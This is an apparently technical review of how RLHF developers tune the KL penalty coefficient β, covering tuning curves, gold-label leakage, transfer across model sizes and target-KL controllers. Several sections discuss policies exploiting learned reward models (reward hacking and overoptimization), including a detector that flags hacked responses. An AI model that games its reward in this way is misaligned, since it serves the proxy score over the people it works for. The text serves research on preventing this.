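Two such curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network did better after that. Curves in the optimizer comparison by Kasimbeg and colleagues crossed similarly, at about five trials.

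Trials of different methods can also take different amounts of time. In another experiment, Dodge and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying the number of trials by each method's average training time. The simplest of three text classifiers was best for budgets under 2 hours, a second was best between about 6 hours and a day, and the slowest to train was best at 10 days. If a mitigation's tuning curve is plotted against time in the same way, extra time per trial stretches the curve to the right, and one-time work such as training an ensemble shifts the whole curve to the right.

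### An example with equal peaks

Take five configurations of each method, with these invented gold scores:

- baseline: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0
- mitigation: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0

For two draws, the weights in the formula are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the baseline's expected best is (0 + 0.6 + 2.5 + 5.6 + 9)/25 = 0.71. The last column of the table gives the advantage when the developer never tries the same configuration twice.

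| Draws | Baseline | Mitigation | Advantage | Advantage without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0 |

The baseline needs four draws to reach an expected score of 0.87, which the mitigation reaches after one. If a developer is satisfied with that score, the mitigation saves three training runs. It also saves all the labels for choosing a configuration, since there is only one. Picking the best of four would take about 1,600 labels at 390 each, or about 17,000 at 4,400 each. When human labels cost more than training, most of the saving is in labels.

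The last column supports the sceptic. People usually tune a single number like β on a grid, without repeating values, so after five runs the developer has tried every value and the two methods tie. The formula for random draws makes the baseline look harder to tune than it is on a grid.

The result also depends on the range of values searched. If the developer knows enough about β to exclude the two worst baseline configurations, the baseline's expected score rises to 0.77 after one draw and 0.88 after two. The mitigation's advantage then falls to 0.10 with one draw and 0.05 with two.

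All these figures hold only if the developer always recognizes the best configuration drawn. In practice, the developer chooses by a noisy or biased score and may miss the best one. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. Coste and colleagues' formula for best-of-n uses the same weights as a tuning curve for draws without repeats, but it averages the gold scores of answers ranked by proxy reward.

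### How many trials it takes to measure a tuning curve

Estimates of a tuning curve can be badly wrong when they rest on few trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two kinds of neural network for classifying documents, using two samples of 25 trials. In one sample, the second network overtook the first after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in the other sample it never did.

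The choice of estimator also matters, though less than this variation between samples. The formula above tends to underestimate the true curve, while the version without repeats is unbiased. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) still recommends the biased version because its estimates vary less and were closer to the truth on average in simulations. In a test with budgets of 15 to 30 trials, the unbiased version more often led to choosing the worse of two models.

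Lourie and colleagues put confidence bands around the curve. They start with upper and lower bounds on F(y), the probability that one random configuration scores at most y. Raising these bounds to the power k bounds the distribution of the best of k draws, which gives a band for its median. They prefer the median to the mean because it is simple to interpret, since half of all searches do better, and because a band for the mean requires known limits on the possible scores. If scores have a continuous distribution, a 95% band contains the entire median curve in exactly 95% of experiments, whatever the shape of the distribution. The standard alternative, resampling the observed trials, produces bands that often miss the true curve at larger budgets.

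Lourie and colleagues found that bounding the first k steps of a tuning curve at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 · k trials, so a claim about the first five trials needs about 31 training runs per method. At four GPU-hours and 390 labels per run, that is about 125 GPU-hours and 12,000 labels per method. Showing that a mitigation is easier to tune therefore takes far more compute and labels than any single developer would save by using it. The effort makes sense if many developers then rely on the result.

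A narrower search range makes any method look easier to tune, and confidence bands do not correct for that. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison needs fair search ranges. They chose their own ranges by intuition and past experience.

### Evidence from 160,000 training runs

The largest body of evidence on tuning budgets comes from a different kind of training, in which policies learn only from fixed datasets of recorded behavior. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies to control simulated robots, navigate mazes and play Atari games. They used ten algorithms and 114 datasets, and the training took nearly a million GPU-hours. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried 200 configurations, and they tested each policy on 100 episodes. They did not need human labels because the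 simulator provides the true score.

On the continuous-control tasks, such as moving a robot, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On the Atari games, the rankings mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a compromise, but warn that the continuous-control rankings can still change after that.

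Tuning β alone should take fewer trials than tuning the continuous-control algorithms, which had between five and twelve hyperparameters each. Nine values of β, each double the last, cover 0.001 to 0.26. Still, the continuous-control result suggests that a budget large enough to find good configurations of a mitigation and a baseline may be too small to show which is better.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more across configurations than across random seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

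A developer should therefore spend the first trials on different configurations and repeat runs only for the best few. If a mitigation has a flat sensitivity curve, most of its configurations may already be as close together in performance as that best quarter. Further tuning would then mostly select configurations that happened to get lucky seeds.

A good default can replace some of this search. For six of the algorithms, Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of configurations from other tasks and used the median value of each numerical setting as a new default. They tested these defaults on 25 environments they hadn't used to choose them. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that produced the data, the average of the middle half of scores rose from 0.47 with the software library's defaults to 0.70 with the new ones. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the new defaults provided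 half the improvement of full tuning without any trials on the new task.

The tuning curves in the worked example start from a random draw, so they don't account for a good default. If the baseline had a default that scored 0.8 on the first trial, the mitigation's advantage would be 0.07 instead of 0.37, although the mitigation could have a good default too.

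## What the tuned baseline was allowed to see

In most published comparisons, the researchers choose the tuned baseline's β with the gold signal, which can make the baseline look better than it would be in practice. This is gold-signal leakage, and it takes two forms:

- Reused labels: the gold judgements that choose β also grade the chosen model, so its reported score is too high.
- Unavailable labels: the researcher chooses β with gold judgements that a real user would not have. The user then can't reproduce the tuned baseline, even if its reported score is accurate.

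Collecting fresh labels for the final grade fixes the problem of reused labels, but it does not help a user who has no labels to tune with.

### How much reused labels inflate a score

Suppose a researcher tries k values of β that are all equally good, and measures the win rate of each with 400 comparisons. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The researcher reports the highest rate, which overstates the true one by the expected maximum of k noise draws. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the overstatement is:

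| Values tried | In standard errors | With 400 labels each | With 1,600 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 7 | 1.35 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 18 | 1.82 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

The real overstatement is usually smaller, because configurations tested on the same prompts share some of their error, and shared error cannot affect which one scores highest. When half of the variance is shared, the overstatement for seven values falls from 3.4 points to 2.4.

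The overstatement also falls when the configurations differ in quality. With two values of β and 400 labels each, it is 1.4 points if they are equally good but only 0.03 points if one is truly 10 points better, because the better one then almost always scores higher despite the noise.

Reusing labels therefore favors methods with flat sensitivity curves. Suppose a baseline has one clearly best value of β and a mitigation has four equally good values, both with a true peak win rate of 55%. With 400 labels per value, the baseline's reported peak is about right, but the mitigation's is about 2.6 points too high, so the mitigation seems to win at the peak only because its curve is flat.

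### Tuning on the test set, measured

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this inflation by training 36,000 classifiers. They did 30 runs for each of eight model architectures on each of five benchmarks. In each run, they split the data at random into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 random configurations. They then picked the configuration with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set.

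The table shows how often both rules picked the same configuration. The other columns give ranges over the eight architectures, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Same configuration | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (digit signals) | 40% | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 48% | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
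| RTE (textual entailment) | 25% | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 12% | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 19% | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |

The gain was statistically significant for all 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark, but in 35 of them it was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation. On 2,000 new images similar to CIFAR-10, the configurations chosen by the two rules scored about the same.

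RTE is the closest of the five to a human evaluation, with only about 509 test examples per run. If all 30 configurations had been equally good and their errors independent, the formula above would predict a gain of about 4 points. The measured gains were between a third and two thirds of that.

Rankings hardly changed. On three benchmarks, the eight architectures ranked in the same order under both rules. On each of MRPC and CoLA, one neighboring pair swapped places, and the models in those pairs were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. A mitigation that ties with a tuned baseline is similarly close to it, so reused labels could easily decide which of the two comes out ahead. Choosing the wrong one would do little harm, since the two are nearly equal.

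These results are reassuring about reused labels, within limits. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, and they warn that methods that learn from earlier results, including tuning by hand, could inflate scores more. They also tuned every architecture the same way, whereas comparing a baseline tuned on the test set with a mitigation tuned on separate data would favor the baseline.

The validation sets had gold labels from the same source as the test labels, so both rules describe tuning with gold labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a developer without them would have done.

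### Labels that a real user lacks

When a large reward model supplies the gold signal, researchers can get as many gold judgements as they like. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tried six KL coefficients, from 0 to 0.2, for each of its two smaller policies. In another experiment, it retuned the coefficient for each length of reward model training. With human judges, each of those searches would require a new round of labels.

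The gold model also stands for something the user doesn't have. A developer who could query a much better reward model without limit would normally train the policy against it and have much less need for either β or a mitigation.

Offline reinforcement learning, the training on recorded data that Omi and colleagues studied, has had this problem for years. It is meant to avoid trial and error in the real environment, but researchers commonly choose hyperparameters by running the trained policies in a simulator of that environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that this tuning is often extensive and undocumented, so published scores partly reflect how much tuning each team did.

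Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, examined how the choice of algorithm depends on the online evaluation budget, meaning the number of trained policies that a developer can test in the real environment. They reanalyzed published results with the tuning-curve formula of Dodge and colleagues. On one simulated robot, plain imitation of the recorded behavior had the highest expected score when the developer could test only one policy, at 1,794 against 1,773 for CQL, a more elaborate algorithm. With three policies, imitation still led by 2,179 to 2,072. With 30, CQL reached 2,832, and a paper would normally report only that figure. (Imitation had just three configurations, so it could not improve any further.)

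A tuned baseline's peak score corresponds to the 30-policy figure, so it only applies to a developer who can afford the same search.

Jackson and colleagues distinguish four settings by what a developer may do before and after deployment. They carry over to RLHF fairly directly, although the right-hand column is an analogy and not part of their paper:

| Offline reinforcement learning | Equivalent in RLHF |
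|---|---|
| Train one policy and deploy it | Set β by a default or a rule |
| Train several policies, test them, deploy the best | Have people compare models trained with several values of β |
| Deploy one policy, then switch according to results | Choose between released models by users' reactions |
| Deploy one policy and keep training it | Collect new comparisons and train further |

Most papers on overoptimization use a tuned baseline from the second row but don't report how many judgements the search used. A claim that a mitigation needs less tuning mainly concerns the first row, or the second row when few judgements are available.

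Jackson and colleagues also measure the budget more realistically. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count policies and leave researchers to get a reliable score for each, while the newer protocol counts single test episodes, each of which gives one noisy score. An algorithm uses the results so far to choose which policy to test next. A human comparison is also a noisy observation, so a developer could similarly stop collecting labels for values of β that are clearly losing.

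### What a few hundred labels can do

Defenders of the tuned baseline can reply that developers do collect human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that developers must evaluate the final system with held-out human judgements, because a high reward-model score is not enough. Anyone who follows this advice has raters available, who could also compare outputs from a few values of β.

A small gold budget is also easier to justify here than in offline reinforcement learning. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov note that their method does not account for the risks of testing a policy in areas such as driving or healthcare. Rating a language model's bad answers is much less dangerous, so the main limit is the cost of labels.

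Suppose the developer has 400 comparisons and spreads them evenly over five values of β, which gives 80 each. The chance of ranking two of those values correctly depends on how far apart their true win rates are:

| True difference in win rate | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 99% |
| 10 points | 90% |
| 3 points | 65% |

A few hundred labels are therefore enough to avoid choosing a collapsed model, but not to find the exact best β. A mitigation that performs well across a wide range of settings still has some advantage, because the developer will often choose a β that scores a few points below the baseline's best.

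The reply fails for developers who retrain often. A team that trains a new reward model every week may collect ratings for the final release but be unable to repeat the search each time. The reply also fails if the developer uses the ratings meant for the final check to choose β, because those ratings are then no longer held out.

### Tuning β or improving the reward model

The developer could also use the new labels to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons improved very little on near-chance performance, but that they improved steadily with more. The gains came from new data. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as many raised it substantially.

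Whether labels are better used to tune β or to retrain the reward model depends on how many comparisons the developer already has. Suppose a search over β would take 2,000 labels and gain 3 points of win rate. For a developer with 46,000 comparisons, the number of prompts that Coste and colleagues used for reward-model training, adding those labels to the dataset instead would enlarge it by about 4%. If the win rate grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, a 4% increase gives 0.06 of the gain from a doubling. Retraining would then match the search only if doubling the data added 49 points, which is implausible.

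With only 2,000 comparisons to start from, the same labels would double the dataset, just where Gao and colleagues saw reward models begin to improve. Retraining is then probably the better choice. (The logarithmic growth and the 3-point gain are assumptions for illustration.)

The same labels can partly serve both purposes. When a rater compares responses from two models trained with different values of β, that preference pair can also train a reward model. Such pairs may be especially useful because they cover the kind of responses the optimized policy now produces. But the retrained reward model could need a different β, and the developer would have no fresh labels left to choose it with.

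Some researchers use all the new labels to train the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of reward-model training and policy optimization, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model simulating the labels. The KL coefficient stays constant at 0.0001.

A mitigation should be compared with both uses of the gold labels: tuning the baseline and retraining the reward model. If a developer has enough labels to tune the baseline but would gain more by retraining, the fair comparison is with a retrained reward model and an untuned β.

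### Mitigations use the gold signal too

Researchers often use the gold signal to choose a mitigation's own settings. For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues present the variance-penalized ensemble with λ = 0.5 because they found it performed best. This leakage probably matters little, because λ hardly needs tuning. For PPO, they also chose the KL coefficient that gave each method the best final gold score.

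Larger searches give more room for inflation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) proposes a mitigation called InfoRM, a reward model that first compresses each response into a short vector to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. The method also penalizes the policy when its responses land in unusual places in that vector space.

Miao and colleagues chose the KL penalty coefficient from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, "manually adjusting to achieve optimal results". Their own method had 18 possible combinations, from three compression weights, two vector lengths and three distinct penalty weights. Suppose they had tried all 18, every option for both methods was equally good, and each was scored on 400 labels. Using the same labels to choose the settings and report the results would then overstate the mitigation by 4.6 points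 and the baseline by 3.6, giving the mitigation a one-point advantage from the larger search alone.

Giving both methods the same gold access makes the comparison fairer but doesn't settle it for users who have no gold labels. Two methods that tie when tuned with gold labels might perform differently without them, with the baseline losing 10 points and the mitigation 2. A robustness claim is about this difference, so it needs a second comparison in which the researcher chooses both methods' settings by a procedure that uses no gold labels.

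### Choosing a distance instead of β

The proxy reward can't choose β, because the value that scores highest on it will tend to give the most overoptimized model.

The KL divergence from the starting model can also be measured without labels. Lambert writes that researchers follow it closely and compare it between runs, because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. They can use it to rule out extreme values of β, but not to choose the best of the remaining ones.

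A target-KL controller automates the adjustment. The developer chooses a target T, and the controller changes β during training to keep the measured KL, D, close to it. In a common form of the rule, each update multiplies β by

1 + η · (D − T)/T

where η sets the speed of adjustment. If the target is 10 nats, the measured KL is 15 and η is 0.1, β rises by 5%. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClaHF*, use a controller of this kind to apply RLHF to text classification, with upper and lower limits on β.

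With the controller, a developer chooses the target instead of β, and also has to set the update rate and the limits. In text classification, the developer can check the target against the true labels, but a developer training a chatbot has no such check.

Choosing a target may still be easier than choosing β. The target does not depend on the scale of the reward model, and mistakes in it cost less. In the model used earlier for mistakes in β, halving β quadruples the KL, so the two kinds of mistake compare as follows:

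| Mistake | Share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|
| Target KL twice its best value | 92% |
| Target KL half its best value | 95% |
| β half its best value | 61% |
| β double its best value | 85% |

This worked example assumes the controller reaches its target. It also doesn't show that developers can guess the right KL to within a factor of two. If their typical error is a factor of four, they are no better off than with a factor-of-two error in β.

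A developer also can't copy the KL target from another method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. A target that suits plain PPO could be too strict or too loose for PPO with a mitigation.

If the controller works well, it weakens the case for mitigations because it can make the baseline more robust without additional reward models. A study of robustness should therefore include it as a second baseline.

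### Letting a language model judge

A developer can also have a language model compare the outputs for several values of β. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, citing earlier evidence that it agrees well with people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold signal for its two larger policies. A real developer could obtain the tuned baseline in such experiments by paying for the same judge.

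The judge's errors do less harm when it only chooses between configurations. Picking the best of six models is like best-of-n sampling with n = 6, applied to whole models. By the best-of-n formula, this moves the distribution of responses at most about 1 nat from that of a randomly picked model. Training against the judge could move the policy much further.

That limit doesn't protect against errors that the judge shares with the proxy. If both score long answers higher, the judge will select the β that let the policy exploit length the most. A few human comparisons between the selected model and one trained with a stronger penalty could reveal this.

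### Detecting reward hacking without labels

Miao and colleagues offer a more direct approach, a statistic that is meant to rise when the policy starts to exploit the reward model. It works in four steps:

1. InfoRM converts responses from the starting model and from the trained policy into vectors.
2. For each of the policy's responses, the method computes the Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's average. This is a distance that takes into account how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction.
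3. If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value.
4. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01.

Under the normality assumption, about 1% of the starting model's responses would count as outliers at that threshold. In the experiments, the MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply when the policy began to exploit the reward model.

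Miao and colleagues used the MOP to choose two of the mitigation's settings for Llama2-7B, the weight on compression and the weight on the penalty for unusual responses. The MOP rose late in training when either weight was below 0.1, but stayed low at 0.1 and above. They recommend 0.1 because a higher weight could discard useful information or restrict the policy too much. GPT-4 win rates on this model also favored 0.1 for both weights.

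However, the detector only provides a lower limit. It can show that 0.05 is too weak but not that 1 is too strong, because a policy that barely changes also has a low MOP. The developer has to add a rule, such as choosing the weakest setting that passes. That rule should work if the gold score peaks just before hacking begins. Otherwise, it will be too cautious or too lax.

Miao and colleagues could have used the same idea to set β for the baseline, but they used it instead to decide when to stop training with a standard reward model. On two datasets, GPT-4 judged this early stopping better than a standard reward model with a KL penalty whose coefficient had been tuned by hand. If a KL penalty acts only like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, a well-chosen coefficient should have done about as well. Either the two are not equivalent in this setting, or the hand-tuned coefficient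 was not the best one.

A developer who wants to use the detector still has to train InfoRM, because outliers in the standard reward model's own vector space did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The baseline would therefore need a second reward model just for tuning, though that model could learn from the same comparisons as the first.

The evidence that the detector works also relies on a judge. To identify hacked responses, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content. If a policy learned to state falsehoods confidently, its responses might not meet any of these criteria, and they might not be outliers either.

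Results from offline reinforcement learning suggest that selection rules of this kind can be unreliable. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several ways to rank policies from recorded data alone. None was best in every setting, and choosing at random was sometimes as good or better, especially with a small budget. A rule that favored policies close to the recorded behavior often did reasonably well. They suggest it may act as a conservative safeguard, much as choosing the model with the lowest KL would in RLHF.

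*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It compares TOReL, which tunes hyperparameters without online tests, with an algorithm that tunes them online. The online algorithm needed many tests to find good settings reliably, and on one simulated robot it did not match TOReL within the budget tested.

The same paper points out that a rival method for evaluating policies offline has hyperparameters that need online tuning. A hacking detector can have the same problem, since someone must choose its vector length, its p-value threshold and how high the MOP may go before training stops. A developer without gold labels would have to take those values from someone else's task, as they would a default β or KL target.

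## Whether a tuned coefficient carries over to a new model or task

Reusing a value of β tuned elsewhere is safe only if the best value stays about the same when the model or task changes. In that case, a developer can tune β once on a small model and use it everywhere, so a more robust method adds little. Otherwise, the developer has to repeat the search for each new run, which makes robustness more valuable.

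If a tuned coefficient carries over from a small model to a large one, tuning on the small model could save a lot of compute. For *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with DPO. An average run took about 23 GPU-hours at 0.6 billion parameters and 165 at 14 billion, so ten runs on the small model take less compute than one and a half on the large one.

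### A stable KL distance is not a stable β

The earliest evidence for transfer concerns the KL distance and comes from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. A much larger reward model gave similar results. The researchers tested only two policy sizes, which they list as a limitation.

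These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't test whether β transfers. If the starting model's proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, as in the earlier worked example, a completed run ends at a KL of s²/(2β²). The β that reaches a given KL is therefore

β = s / √(2 · KL)

Suppose the best KL is 10 nats for both a small and a large policy. If the standard deviation of reward across the small policy's responses, s, is 1, its best KL penalty coefficient, β, is 0.22. If the large policy writes more uniform responses and its s is 0.5, its best β is 0.11. With the small policy's β, the large policy would reach only 2.5 nats and get 85% of its peak gain. If the large policy's s were 2 instead, the same β would let it reach 40 nats, and it would keep 61% of its peak gain.

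Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes this problem, but the KL distance reached by a run that stops early also depends on how fast the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the smaller one after the same number of steps. A stable KL distance would therefore mainly help a developer who uses a target-KL controller, because they could tune the target on a small model and reuse it.

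In DPO, lowering β can even reduce KL, the reverse of its usual effect. Let Δ be the log-ratio log(π/π₀) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its gradient is −β · σ(−βΔ) · ∇Δ. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so Δ is zero and the gradient is −(β/2) · ∇Δ. A smaller β therefore weakens the first updates, much as a lower learning rate would.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) confirms this on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. At very small β, the policy hardly moved from the starting model, although the exact solution is far from it. This happened at larger β with plain gradient descent than with AdamW, the more common optimizer. A β tuned with one optimizer may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same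 model and data.

### Different sizes tolerate different distances

Later work also casts doubt on the stable KL distance. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries. They ran more than 40 configurations, including six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5.

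At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at every coefficient and never beat its starting model, even at half that learning rate. It collapsed at KL distances similar to those the other two had reached without collapsing. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the safe distance depends on the model. Interpolating between the smaller and larger models would not have predicted this failure.

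Each configuration was run only once, so some of the pattern could be chance. But one unlucky seed can't explain a failure at all six coefficients.

Çağatan and Akgün's baseline with a KL penalty, however, remained stable at all three sizes with the same β (0.05) and learning rate (10⁻⁶). The experiment is therefore evidence against a transferable KL distance and weak evidence for a transferable β. They normalized the rewards, which may have helped. They did not report other values of β at each size, so 0.05 may not have been the best value for any of them. The largest model moved only a short distance from its starting point, which could mean that the penalty was stronger than necessary.

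A mitigation's own settings can also fail to transfer. Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalized varied responses. With a coefficient of 0.05, this did about as well as the KL penalty on the smallest model, but none of the six coefficients tested gave a stable improvement on the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The number of training steps may transfer even less well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares policies of four sizes, all trained with β = 0.02 and the same 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of the run, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. A developer who copied the run length from a small policy would have trained the largest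 one far past its peak. A higher β might have prevented this, but the comparison across policy sizes didn't test one.

### DPO grids at five model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues provide the most direct test of transfer, although they used DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same three learning rates and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) at every size and extra configurations at some sizes. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks judged by a language model and seven benchmarks with fixed answers.

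On the chat benchmarks, the nine shared configurations ranked similarly across the two smallest models (rank correlation 0.70) and across the three larger ones (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between a smaller and a larger model was negative, so configurations that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the best configuration for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine for the 4-billion-parameter model.

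Such a mistake can leave the model worse than it was before training. At 4 billion parameters, the best configuration was 176 Elo points above the starting model, and the worst was about 119 points below it.

However, on the main dataset, the best β for the average of all benchmarks was 0.01 at every model size, while the best learning rate changed. This gives some support to the sceptic, who would tune β once and retune only the learning rate. But 0.01 was also the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower and may differ between sizes.

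Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the grid with a second preference dataset. The middle column of the table shows how much was lost by using the first dataset's best configuration on the second, on a scale from 0 (the best of the nine configurations) to 1 (the worst). The last column shows how well the ranking of configurations after 30% of training on the first dataset agreed with the final ranking.

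| Model size | Loss from changing dataset | Rank correlation, early and final |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The configuration transferred perfectly between datasets on the smallest model and as badly as possible on the two largest. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have wrongly expected the configuration to transfer on the two largest. These figures come from one training seed per configuration and one pair of datasets.

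As a remedy, Mahadik and colleagues recommend short runs on the target model. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration that led after 30% of training was also the best at the end. Running nine configurations for 30% of training and finishing only the leader takes as much compute as 3.4 full runs, or 2.4 more than training once. Short runs don't reduce the number of gold judgements per configuration.

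Short runs may be less reliable for tuning β when training against a reward model, because a low β can look best early and lead to collapse later. The 4-billion-parameter policy that peaked at step 320 would have shown no sign of decline after 30% of its run.

Researchers have had more success transferring hyperparameters in pretraining. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) uses a parametrization designed for transfer and reports only a small penalty for training a 483-million-parameter model with the best learning rate for a 58-million-parameter one. But *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the best learning rate for large models and datasets was higher than the trend from smaller ones predicted. Both results concern the learning rate, and neither provides a rule for β.

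### Rankings at default settings

If the best settings change with model size, a comparison at fixed settings may favor different methods at different sizes. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found such a reversal in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models, scored by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

At 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, 38.7%. At 7 billion, the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and fine-tuning at 76.4%. The 7 billion runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion and therefore attributes the reversal to scale. Part of the change was in formatting, since SimPO's answers at 7 billion followed the required format especially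 well.

Li also compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than plain DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. The test could have missed real differences among the others, because plain DPO's accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a variant's results are equally noisy, a difference must be about 8 points or more for the corrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the best variant was 4.1 points ahead of plain DPO.

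Li kept β at 0.1 for the main preference methods and used published defaults for the variants, so the study compares untuned methods. The same β also has a different effect in SimPO than in DPO, because SimPO divides the log-probability of a response by its length. For a 100-token answer, β = 0.1 in SimPO weights the log-probability as β = 0.001 would in DPO. This might explain some of SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters, although SimPO came first at 7 billion with the same setting.

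The results still matter to a developer who never tunes, because they show that the best default can change with scale. But Li's study measured mathematical accuracy, which a program can check, so it provides little evidence about how models exploit a learned reward model.

### Sweeps across tasks and rewards

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all with 2-billion-parameter policies. The runs covered three settings: summarization with a learned reward model, summarization with a rule-based reward, and helpful and harmless dialogue with a learned reward model. Each algorithm was tuned over a grid of three learning rates (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵), three KL coefficients (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of a hyperparameter specific to that algorithm.

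The best KL coefficient differed between settings for at least twelve of the algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. For DPO, it was 0.05 with the rule-based reward and 0.3 with either learned reward. The best value changed for ten algorithms when the reward changed on the summarization task, and for six when the task changed but the reward was still a learned one. The source of the reward may therefore matter more than the task.

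But the best value can also change by chance when a sensitivity curve is flat. If all three coefficients were equally good, the same one would win in all three settings about one time in nine, or for about two of the algorithms, compared with the four for which it did. The list of winners doesn't show how much score a developer would lose by keeping the old coefficient, and a claim of robustness depends on the size of that loss.

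Spangher and colleagues observe that the best runs tended to use low learning rates and that the best KL coefficients were toward the low end of the range. Their published list supports the first observation better than the second, since it includes the three coefficients about equally often. They also suggest either limiting the size of the updates or holding the policy close to its starting point, because doing both may restrict it too much. If so, the best KL coefficient depends on the learning rate, and a developer who changes one should check the other.

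The scoring limits what the study can show about overoptimization. The researchers first selected runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. For the policies trained on learned rewards, they then had a 7-billion-parameter model compare outputs with the starting model's on 200 prompts, and they estimate that it was right about 70% of the time. Because the proxy reward was used in choosing the coefficients, they may be lower than if they had been chosen with a gold signal.

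### What a small sweep can promise a large run

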